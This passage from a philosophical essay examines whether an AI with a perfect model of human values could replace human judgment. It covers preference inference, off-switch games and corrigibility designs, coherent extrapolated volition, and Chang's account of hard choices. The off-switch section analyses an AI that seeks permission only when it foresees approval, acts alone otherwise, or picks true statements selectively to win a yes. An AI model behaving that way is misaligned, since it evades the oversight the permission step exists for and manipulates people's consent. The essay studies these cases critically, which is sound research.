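| Value to him of his own house | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Value to him of the house next door | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| How he decides | Weighs gains and losses correctly | Counts the loss of anything he owns at twice its size |
| Lowest price at which he would sell his house | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Highest price he would pay for the other | $250,000 | $250,000 |

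If the council takes his house and pays him $400,000, he loses $100,000 in value under the first explanation and gains $150,000 under the second. Watching him buy and sell more houses wouldn't show which is right, because both explanations predict the same prices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It models a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns what she wants into behavior and includes all her biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The paper assumes that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching her.

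When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation of a person's behavior, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse and is consistently bad at getting it. An AI that adopted the opposite explanation would predict her behavior perfectly and work against everything she wanted.

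People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what is reasonable, and that an AI would need some too. Most people would reject the theory that Martin is trying to lose money. It is harder to say whether his attachment to his home is a value or a mistake, and reasonable people could disagree.

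An AI might learn more by examining people's thought processes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who seems very confident. She stays in the hand, either because she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and judges from his manner that he will win. Inspecting her reasoning could show which explanation is right, provided the AI could distinguish her thoughts about cards from her thoughts about Bob. This might not be enough in Martin's case. Even a complete account of how his brain produces the figure of $500,000 would not settle whether to call the process love of his home or bias.

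Recent work tries to narrow the possibilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that experiments in changed environments may reveal more about people's values than observed choices alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training on tasks for which researchers already know what people want. That could help an AI recognize ordinary mistakes, but somebody would have to say what Martin wants before his case could serve as training data. The AI could also ask Martin, but these models treat his answer as more behavior to explain, and it might be biased too.

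### Putting permission into the payoffs

In the off-switch game, an action is worth *U* whether the person allows it or the AI acts without asking. Garber and colleagues list this among their simplifying assumptions, and it is reasonable for studying when uncertainty will make an AI defer. But it means that human judgment in the game only informs the AI. It doesn't settle what the action is worth, because *U* is fixed before anyone asks her, and it doesn't authorize the action, because acting with permission is worth no more than acting without it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of assistance games in general: the AI is uncertain which utility function a person has but always assumes that she has one.

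An AI that knows *U* therefore has no reason to ask, but only because the payoffs don't include any other reason for asking. Suppose permission matters in itself, as it seemed to when a man took his neighbor's ladder, and closing the gates without it lowers the payoff by 1. At *p* = 1, acting without asking is now worth 9, and asking a town that never errs is worth 10. The AI still asks, even though it knows that closing the gates is good and that the town will say yes. Any reduction greater than zero gives the same result.

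If the town errs 5% of the time, asking is worth 9.5 on average, which is still better than 9. But an AI with a perfect value model would know in advance which answers would be wrong, so it wouldn't have to rely on the average.

| What the AI foresees | Ask | Act, if the cost is 1 | Act, if the cost is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town will say yes | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| The town will mistakenly say no | 0 | 9 | −1 |

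With a penalty of 1 for acting without asking, the AI asks the town only when it expects a yes, and acts alone when it expects a mistaken no. To prevent this, the penalty has to be greater than the benefit of the action, so larger benefits require larger penalties.

The alternative is to rule out acting without permission, whatever the benefit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five scores in order of priority. The top score is +1 if the AI waits for the person's decision and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off, and the usefulness of the task comes last. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game this AI always waits, regardless of what it knows or how often the person errs.

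Benavoli and colleagues propose a similar design for shutdown instructions. A fixed bonus for obeying might be too small if the AI has enough tasks to finish, and an infinite bonus would make all obedient options look equally good. Their AI therefore ranks its options by obedience first and compares usefulness only among options that tie.

Under a strict rule, the town loses a benefit of 10 whenever it mistakenly refuses a good proposal. With a 5% error rate, the average loss is 0.5 per good proposal. Someone who values permission only as evidence will see that loss as pure waste. The rule also doesn't guarantee good results, since people can approve harmful proposals. Nayebi proves that an AI can always wait and still do more harm than good. To show that his design benefits people on average, he has to assume, among other things, that they refuse whenever they expect an action to leave them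 worse off.

An AI that has to ask might also try to get a yes. One of Nayebi's scores penalizes false statements, but an AI could still choose which true statements to make.

Somebody also has to decide which actions need permission and whose permission counts. Benavoli and colleagues point out that "shut down when told" is a fairly clear instruction, but broader moral rules are hard to interpret. Asking 1,000 residents before opening each valve would make the water system useless. For the dam, the AI could treat a majority vote as the town's permission and flood forty homes, or it could require a yes from every owner in the valley, which would let Martin block the flooding by himself.

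## Whether idealized values are there to be computed

If the AI at the dam needs the residents' permission, they can refuse a good plan or approve a bad one. Some have hardly thought about the reservoir, and others would change their minds if they knew more, so the AI could act on their idealized values instead. If those values are definite and a superintelligence can compute them, it seems to have little reason to ask the residents anything.

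### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) begins his proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone now alive. The AI would start with a model of each person's mind and predict what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modeled Fred is horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.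 The AI would also imagine people talking and growing up together for longer, because people form their values with others.

Yudkowsky names three ways a person's volition may be unclear. It has "spread" when the AI can't predict which way it would go. It has "muddle" when it contradicts itself, as when a resident would complain whether or not the council flooded the valley. It has "distance" when the person as she is now would find the answer hard to understand.

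Where people's future depends on decisions they haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. Where their extrapolated wishes conflict, it should act only on strong agreement. This differs from a majority vote because the strength of each wish counts. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose the strengths add up. If 960 residents each favor flooding the valley with a strength of 1 and the 40 who live there each oppose it with a strength of 25, the opponents prevail by 1,000 to 960. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing.

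Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example of partial agreement. Nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

### Why not write down good values?

In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Programmers who wrote today's liberal democratic values into an AI could be making a similar mistake, even if those values are much better. Yudkowsky notes that American buses were racially segregated until recently. He suggests that later generations may be just as appalled by something people now consider normal, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages. He means CEV to catch these errors early, by changing the rules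 now if people would predictably be horrified by them later.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, which could give way to a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all if that was humanity's extrapolated wish. He also expected people to move toward direct voting as they became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Living people might therefore regain the final say, but only if humanity's extrapolated wish was for them to have it.

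Nick Bostrom argues more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than people's on most subjects, so people should defer to it where they can. He therefore favors indirect normativity, the strategy that Christiano formalized, because a mistake in a list of values that people wrote themselves could be permanent. The argument is strong for questions with a factual answer, such as whether the reservoir will lower water bills. It applies to what the town should value only if there are facts about that too.

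Yudkowsky recommends much less deference between people. If Fred has heard the argument for box B and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over his protests. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering in one another's lives. A trustworthy AI with a perfect value model would have neither fault. If Fred's protest still matters then, it must be because his judgment has an authorizing role, which Yudkowsky doesn't give as a reason.

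He considered having a "Last Judge", a living person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he worried that a judge from the present could reject a better future for bad reasons, just as many Americans of 1800, including abolitionists, would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000. Without a judge, though, nobody would notice an extrapolation that had gone wrong.

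### The ideal self as the authority

Proposals like CEV often rest on what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of her would value it. On this view, her idealized self's attitudes make things valuable, rather than merely reflecting values that exist independently.

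The view explains how people can be wrong about their own values. In Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and she would reject the feeling if she understood where it came from.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* extends the idea to what is right, and compares finding that out to counting. Someone can miscount six apples on a table, and a pill that made her see seven wouldn't add an apple. Likewise, a pill that made her want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because "right", as she uses it now, refers to the result of extrapolating her current mind.

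On this view, actual people supply the starting data, but their ideal versions have the authority. If the real Rosa would vote to flood the valley and ideal Rosa would oppose it, the real Rosa is mistaken. An AI would need information about the real Rosa to compute ideal Rosa's answer, but a perfect value model already contains that information.

### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

Carlsmith long found idealizing subjectivism plausible, but he has three objections to treating an ideal self as the final authority on what someone should value.

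The first problem is circularity. Some changes improve a person's judgment, while others, such as brainwashing, replace it. An AI can't tell them apart by asking which changes lead to the person's true values, because the ideal self is supposed to define those values. It could use whichever changes she approves of now, but then her present opinion about methods could never be mistaken. Or it could use the changes her ideal self would approve of, but it would first have to know which of her possible selves is the ideal one. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to settle the question by using the best method.

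The idealized self's approval doesn't show that the idealization went well either. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he approved of the change afterwards. More checking doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten must approve every step, we can still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a million years.

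The second objection is that the procedure may have no single result. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. He now sees the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would see it as a truer picture of life. Requiring the ideal self to have full information doesn't clearly settle whether he should read it, since he already knows what it would do to him.

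An ideal self might also be too strange to judge. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light but can't explain their appeal. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, which his giant self tells him would be a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky would give distant idealized selves more power to veto than to demand, so a baffling demand for more cheesecake would count for little. But the giant is both warning against the puppies and demanding the lights, so somebody has to decide whether to treat the message as a veto or a demand.

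The third objection, which borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is that the view makes people too passive. Suppose someone believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. Her rule no longer helps her decide, because she is now the person whose choice she was supposed to follow. At some point she has to choose without copying anyone. Carlsmith also describes a friend who feared that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and whatever procedure produced it.

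Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves, with hypothetical selves as their advisers. He admits that he can't fully explain how these self-creating choices can be more than arbitrary. A defender of CEV could also reply that the simulated people would make such choices too, and that the AI could use the results. But as with the copy of Tomas that agreed to give up his house, it isn't clear why the simulated people's choices should bind the real ones. On Carlsmith's view, the town council should treat a report from the ideal residents as something like expert testimony, which it should take seriously but could reject.

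### The dispute over why to idealize

David Enoch challenged this approach in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If people's attitudes make things valuable, he asked, why prefer ideal attitudes to actual ones? Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) summarizes Enoch's argument with the example of a watch. People put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery couldn't make it wrong. Improving someone's attitudes likewise seems to assume that there is something for them to get right.

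Enoch accepts that ideal attitudes give more believable results than actual ones, but he thinks a theory needs a better reason for using them than getting the results its supporters want. People often seek more information before deciding what is good for them, but Enoch thinks they do so because they assume there is an independent truth to find.

Sobel answers with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organizers might vary the order of the flavors and have her clear her palate between samples. They want her to know what each flavor tastes like, and they don't need to believe that one is best apart from her liking it. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. If Rosa supports the reservoir because she imagines a blue lake, but it would be a mudflat every summer, then she doesn't really want the reservoir the council plans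 to build.

Enoch was not persuaded, as the title of his response, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows. Even if Enoch is wrong, Sobel's defense supports only part of CEV. It gives a reason to correct Rosa's picture of the lake, but no obvious reason to make her more patient, more empathetic or more like the person she wishes she were. Those changes might alter what she wants even when she already understands her options.

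It may also be impossible to give anyone an accurate picture of every option. In earlier work, Sobel asked how a person could compare all her possible first kisses. After experiencing several, she could no longer know what it is like to have never kissed anyone. A superintelligence might simulate her many times, each with a different first kiss, but it would still have to decide how to combine the reports.

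Enoch acknowledged that his objection has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, because they don't have to claim that people already think of value as something their ideal selves create. Jurjako, in *Normative Reasons*, explores this reply as one of two ways to justify idealizing. This reply makes the view easier to defend, but it also means that treating ideal selves as authorities is only a proposal, which people could reasonably decline.

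### What realism and constructivism imply

Enoch (2013), a moral realist, argues in *Taking morality seriously* that there are objective moral truths, such as that people should not humiliate one another, and that these truths can't be reduced to natural facts. As Manne and Sobel explain, he thinks moral claims represent these truths and do more than express someone's attitude.

Enoch supports this in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics* with a joke about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke is funny because the only thing wrong with spinach is that he dislikes it. But someone can sensibly be glad to have grown up in the twentieth century because in the eighteenth he would have accepted slavery. A different upbringing would have changed his opinion, but slavery would still have been wrong. Arbital's version of idealizing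 subjectivism can agree, since the word "wrong", as he uses it now, refers to his present mind. The harder question is whether an eighteenth-century slaveholder was mistaken if his ideal self would still have approved of slavery. A realist can say that he was, but a subjectivist can only say that slavery was wrong by other people's standards.

For a moral realist, human judgment is evidence about moral facts, so a more reliable source of evidence could replace it. Realism is therefore the view most favorable to replacing human judgment, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI could do so. The AI would have to care about the moral facts as well as know them. People would also have trouble checking its discoveries, because they would have to rely on the judgment it had surpassed. And one of the moral facts might be that people are entitled to run their own affairs, in which case an AI that knew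 all of morality would conclude that they should still make those decisions themselves.

Constructivists, such as the philosopher Sharon Street, deny that values exist independently of anyone who values things. On Street's account, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from the standpoint of that person's own values. Idealizing subjectivism is closely related. Constructivism makes living people necessary as the source of values, but that doesn't mean anyone has to ask them. An AI might be better than people at working out what their values imply, just as an accountant may be better at working out what they owe. But the AI would have to keep track of their values, because the right answer could change when those values did. And on this view, if someone's values leave a question open, there is no answer for the AI to compute.

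Carlsmith used to think people could idealize without first settling this debate. If realism is true and careful reflection leads to the truth, idealizing will find it. If realism is true but reflection doesn't reliably lead there, idealizing is still the best anyone can do. If idealizing subjectivism is true, idealizing is correct by definition. He now doubts this argument because it assumes people already have one well-defined procedure to follow.

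### Extrapolating the choice of procedure

Suppose an AI has two reasonable ways to idealize Rosa. In one, she studies the reservoir alone for years until she is calm and fully informed. In the other, she learns the same facts but spends those years among the families in the valley. The first Rosa favors flooding, and the second opposes it. The AI could try to choose between the procedures by asking each ideal Rosa which she would trust.

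| Solitary Rosa trusts | Sociable Rosa trusts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The sociable procedure | The sociable procedure | Both choose the sociable procedure |
| The solitary procedure | The sociable procedure | Each approves of the procedure that made her |
| The sociable procedure | The solitary procedure | Each rejects the procedure that made her |

In the first case, the AI can reasonably follow sociable Rosa, so it can sometimes extrapolate the choice of procedure. The second case seems more likely when the procedures lead to different values. Solitary Rosa may think that living with the families clouded her counterpart's judgment, while sociable Rosa thinks that nobody can understand the loss of a home from a report. Consulting them again will produce the same two answers.

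The AI could instead predict which procedure the real Rosa would choose today. That would give an answer, but her present opinion would then determine the process that was supposed to correct it. Carlsmith also worries that someone's choice of procedure could depend on the weather or what he had for breakfast. If so, Rosa's choice could change from day to day, and the AI would have to decide which day's choice to use.

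One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested idealizing in small steps, with each improved self choosing the next improvement. Carlsmith found this reasonable. Early steps, such as giving Rosa a year free from other worries, might be fairly uncontroversial. But the reader conceded that even simple steps involve value judgments, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

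The different ideal selves could instead negotiate, but the result would also depend on the rules of the negotiation. Arbital describes a danger that Thomas Cederborg found in Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain over what to do. If they can't agree, one delegate chosen at random decides everything. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For each of the others, failing to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 on average. A deal worth nothing to them would be better than that, so the 1% could demand the entire future in exchange for not creating the hell. A different rule for failed negotiations would remove that threat, but the delegates can't choose the rule by negotiating, because that negotiation would already need one.

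Yudkowsky saw that something like this could happen to CEV. He thought different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he would have accepted any that was a good place to live. He also acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

Even so, idealization could rule out many options. Carlsmith notes that his plausible ideal selves might disagree about a lot, but that few of them would be likely to want to spend their lives eating bricks. In the town, every reasonable version of every resident might reject letting the taps run dry, and most might reject evicting families without compensation. The council could rely on these results without choosing among the procedures. If the idealized residents agreed on almost everything, living people would have little left to decide. Nobody knows how much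 they would agree on, and the disagreement between the two Rosas could just as well extend to what kind of people the residents should become.

Where the procedures still disagree, a machine could reasonably toss a coin over a minor choice such as pizza toppings. In the valley, a coin toss would leave forty homes to chance even though 1,000 people who could make the decision were still living in the town.

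## Hard choices and the difference between predicting and deciding

Tossing a coin is a reasonable way to choose between equally good options. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that many choices that look like ties are not ties, and that tossing a coin over them is a mistake. If she is right, even a perfect value model could not find the best option in such a choice, because no option is best until a person commits to one.

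### Two careers on a par

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) uses the example of someone deciding between law and philosophy. Suppose Lena has offers from a law school and a graduate program in philosophy. Law would give her financial security, and philosophy intellectual excitement. If neither seems better for her overall after much thought, she may conclude that they are equally good.

Then she learns that lawyers earn $2,000 a year more than she had assumed. Law with the higher salary is better than law with the lower one, so if the careers had been equally good, the extra money would make law the better choice. But Lena may reasonably find that the extra money doesn't settle her choice. In that case the careers were not equally good, and since neither was better, none of the three usual comparisons holds between them. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

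She concludes that there is a fourth possibility, being "on a par". Options on a par differ greatly in kind but are roughly as good as each other overall, like two student papers that both deserve a B for very different reasons. Unlike equality, parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Law with the higher salary is on a par with philosophy, and philosophy is on a par with law at the lower salary, but the two versions of law are not on a par.

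### Ignorance, incomparability and vagueness

Lena's choice between careers could be hard even if she knew everything relevant to it. Chang illustrates this with a choice between desserts. Someone who has tasted both lemon sorbet and apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to her, so she isn't missing any information. She may still find neither tastier, even after someone improves the pie with whipped cream.

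Options are incomparable if nobody can compare them. Chang thinks people cannot use reason to choose between such options. But people do reason about careers and marriages, and sometimes conclude that one option is right, so she infers that these options are comparable. They may still lack a common unit of measurement. For example, no unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is obviously better.

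Other philosophers think hard choices involve vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and "better" may have borderline cases too. Chang replies that people can settle a borderline case however they like, so if Lena's decision were one, it would be much easier than it is.

Chang uses coin tosses to separate these cases in her chapter on AI, *Human in the Loop!* (2024). The table also shows what a small improvement to one option would do.

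| How the options are related | Effect of a small improvement | Is a coin toss acceptable, according to Chang? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | The improved option is now better | Yes |
| One may be better, but the chooser is uncertain | She may still be uncertain | Yes |
| Incomparable | They may still be incomparable | Yes |
| Borderline case of "better" | It may still be a borderline case | Yes |
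| On a par | They may still be on a par | No |

The small-improvement argument therefore rules out only equality, and Chang needs her other arguments to rule out the rest. Her view of coin tosses is also hard to reconcile with her belief that people can rationally "drift" into an option, for example by studying law because it will please their parents. It isn't clear why people can rationally choose based on their parents' wishes but not on a coin toss.

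### Creating a reason by committing

According to *Hard Choices*, people have two kinds of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as a lawyer's salary. When given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can create a further reason by committing to some feature of one of them. If Lena commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, that excitement becomes a new reason for her to choose it, which may make philosophy the better choice. Another student in the same position could commit to the security of law and make law the better choice for him.

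Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else to accept it, and Lena can withdraw it a moment later. Given reasons also limit what a commitment can do. Nobody can make murder right by committing to it, and if philosophy were clearly worse for Lena, committing to it wouldn't make it better.

If this account is correct, Lena's judgment settles the question by producing an answer that did not exist before. This also limits what a machine can learn by observing her. Chang (2021) argues in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* that people create their value commitments as they choose, so watching their behavior won't fully reveal them.

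### Machines that hand over hard choices

Chang thinks machines will make decisions for people whatever anyone wants, and she doesn't want to stop them. In *Human in the Loop!* she proposes designing them to recognize hard choices. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she says the machine should present these choices to people, who can then commit to an option.

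She leads a project at Oxford to build simple versions of such a system. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. When two candidates are on a par, the software prompts the hiring committee to say which values matter most for the job, and the answer helps shape its later decisions. Another prototype uses a language model to take people through hard choices in their own lives. The project was planned to last one year and use simplified models.

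In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) applies the same idea to fairness. He argues that some competing definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

### Predicting the commitment

An AI with a perfect value model could predict what Lena would commit to before she did. If it predicted that she would worry for a month and then commit to philosophy, it could enroll her tonight and spare her the worry.

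Chang responded to this possibility in a 2025 talk. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that she accepts that machines can predict how people would commit, but says that human and machine values will become misaligned if people don't actually commit. This applies even to an AI that always predicts correctly. If the careers are on a par, philosophy becomes better for Lena only when she commits to it. She hasn't done so tonight, so the AI would be enrolling her in a career that is no better for her than law. Predicting that she will have a reason doesn't give her that reason now, just as knowing that a friend will promise to help on Saturday doesn't oblige the friend to help.

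People prepare now for reasons they expect to have later. A couple may buy a house near a good school before they have children. The AI could similarly reserve Lena's place in the philosophy program while she decides. If she then commits to philosophy, the prediction will have helped her without replacing her decision.

Enrolling Lena without asking is different, because it prevents the event that the AI predicted, which was her own choice. The AI knows only that she would have created a reason. She might commit to philosophy after a happy first year, but if the AI had chosen law, she might have committed to that instead. Her later commitment would not show that philosophy was the better choice when the AI made it.

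If Lena never commits to a career, she never creates the reason that committing would have given her. Judged by her given reasons, she is no worse off, since they left the careers on a par. In an interview, Chang compares this to always following the advice of well-meaning parents. The parents may never choose badly, but the child becomes the person they wanted instead of making herself into someone. How serious this loss is depends on how much it matters for people to shape their own lives. Someone who cares only about how well Lena's life goes may prefer to spare her the month of worry.

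The argument applies only to choices in which people would commit. If the AI foresees that Lena would drift into whichever program replied first, it prevents no commitment by choosing for her. An AI with a perfect value model could therefore leave some hard choices to people and make the rest itself. But it would have to consider that someone who would drift if left alone might commit if asked directly.

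Chang thinks government policies can be on a par too, and flooding the valley might be on a par with building a pipeline. If so, the town might commit to one of them by voting. But her theory is about how a person's will can give that same person reasons. It doesn't explain how 540 residents, by committing to the reservoir, could give the families in the valley a reason to accept it.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

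The difference between predicting and deciding doesn't depend on Chang's theory. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering an intention she already had. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision. Beliefs can work the same way. If someone asks Lena whether she thinks it will rain, she normally considers the weather rather than evidence about her own psychology.

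An AI's forecast answers the theoretical question. If Lena reads it and says, "So I'm going to be a philosopher," she has learned something about herself but hasn't made up her mind. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. The gambler's record suggests that he will gamble again. If he treats this as settling the matter, he avoids the question of whether to gamble, but if he ignores his record, he is unrealistic about himself.

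In 1960 the British physicist Donald MacKay argued that a person might not be right to accept a prediction of her own choice beforehand, even if the prediction is correct. Suppose a scientist examines a woman's brain and works out that she will choose porridge over prunes. The calculation is based on the state of her brain before she hears the prediction. Believing the prediction would put her brain in a different state, which the calculation did not describe. Onlookers could therefore be right to accept the prediction even though she would not be.

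The scientist could try to adjust the prediction for the effect of telling her about it. But the adjusted prediction would be based on her brain having accepted it, so she could reject it without making a mistake.

MacKay's argument doesn't rule out an AI making a correct prediction in secret and acting on it. The argument is also weaker for a prediction of one choice than for a complete description of someone's brain. A woman who loves porridge can hear that she will choose it, believe the prediction, and still choose it.

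*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) uses similar cases to argue that people can decide something even when they are certain what they will decide. In one example, a woman's best friend confidently tells her that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and believes the prediction, but she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to, so she still has to decide. As she comes to see them that way, her confidence in the prediction grows.

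Hieronymi also thinks a prediction cannot replace a decision, because the two answer different questions. A tennis player can predict that she will lose because her opponent is stronger, or decide to lose because she wants to save her strength. So Lena could learn the AI's prediction, trust it completely, and still have to decide.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

Psychologists have looked for evidence that some preferences don't exist until someone asks about them. The best-known evidence comes from experiments Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, in which people compared pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets' average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

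Participants chose between the bets in each pair and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose, and mainly about the size of the prize when they set a price.

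An AI could predict both of a participant's answers correctly without identifying which bet she preferred. She may have had no preference until one of the questions led her to form one. But reversals alone don't prove this, because she might have had a stable preference that one of the questions distorted. People may also be surer of what they want when a choice is more familiar than these bets.

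Reversals also don't show that a newly formed preference carries any special weight. On Chang's account, Lena makes philosophy better by committing to it. Someone who notices the $16 and therefore prices a bet highly hasn't committed to anything. The experiments therefore support the claim that answers can be missing, but not the claim that people create value by supplying them.

Requiring an answer can also hide why someone is undecided. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast two decisions about a runaway trolley. Someone choosing between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers may be torn between two strong priorities, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag probably doesn't care. If both must choose, an AI will receive the same kind of data from each. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting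 people report indecision could considerably reduce how many questions are needed to learn their preferences.

### Is parity only ignorance?

Chang's dessert example is meant to show that a choice can be hard even when nothing is unknown. But a person may be better at comparing similar things than different ones. Suppose law is worth 70 to Lena, law with the higher salary is worth 71, and philosophy is worth 72. She can easily tell that more money is better than less, but she can't detect a difference of less than five points between two very different careers. She will say that neither career is better and that the higher salary doesn't change this. The small-improvement argument relies on these judgments, but Lena makes them even though philosophy is better for her.

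Lena already notices the one-point difference between the two versions of law, so Chang's suggestion of making the improvement large enough to notice wouldn't solve the problem. Chang's stronger reply is that people have authority over matters such as taste. In the choice-blindness experiments, however, some participants defended choices they had not made, which suggests that this authority is at least imperfect.

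If all hard choices are like this one, a superintelligence could find the better option and tell Lena, and her judgment would have only an informing role. But according to Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), most philosophers who work on the subject think at least some choices would stay hard even with full information.

### Does commitment add anything?

A commitment might improve an option in an ordinary way. If Lena commits to philosophy, she will probably work harder and enjoy it more. An AI could predict these benefits and count them in favor of philosophy without supposing that her will creates reasons. But it would have to do the same for law, and check whether she would be as dedicated to a career someone else had chosen for her.

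In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that commitment does more than this, because people can create reasons by willing a fact to be a reason. She compares this to giving a new word its meaning, since in both cases the person acts as if she can succeed. The analogy isn't conclusive, because someone casting a spell also acts as if she can succeed. Chang also argues that people would lack an important kind of freedom if they could only discover reasons and obey them. This explains why someone might want the power to create reasons, but it doesn't prove that anyone has it.

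Kangyu Wang defends a more modest view. He agrees that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but he means that they form a preference where they had none, often by rethinking their aims. On this view, an AI that enrolled Lena before she deliberated would still prevent this change in her, whether or not it would have created a reason.

### Machines without a single scale

Chang says that current AI systems assume one of two options must be better unless they are equal. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, responded to her 2021 article by objecting that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. But a system can weigh many considerations and still use a single scale. Goodman notes that machine learning systems train toward an objective function that reduces success to one number.

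Some systems keep several objectives separate and look for options that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Kangyu Wang points out that this test doesn't identify hard choices, because preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both pass it, even though choosing between them is easy. *The Specification Trap* adds that the system must eventually act on one of the remaining options, so it has to weigh the objectives, pick arbitrarily or ask someone.

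Wang suggests combining several scoring models that give the objectives different weights. If all the models favor the same option, the AI prefers it, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose law scores 9 for security and 4 for excitement, while philosophy scores 4 for security and 9 for excitement. Suppose also that the higher salary raises law's security score to 9.5.

| Option | Model with 60% weight on security | Model with 40% weight on security |
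|---|---|---|
| Law | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Law with the higher salary | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Philosophy | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Both models prefer the higher salary to the lower one, but at either salary they disagree about whether law or philosophy is better. The AI would therefore make the same judgments as Lena in the small-improvement argument. Benavoli and colleagues also represent a person with several competing utility functions, so existing mathematics can describe choices in which neither option is preferred.

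Wang offers his design as a concept and hasn't tested it. Somebody would have to choose the range of weights, and a wider range would make more choices count as hard. Wang doubts that machines should hand every hard choice over to people, because a self-driving car can't stop to consult its passengers each time safety conflicts with comfort. The AI in this example could recognize Lena's choice as hard, but it couldn't resolve it by rethinking its own aims, as she could.

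### Tests of language models

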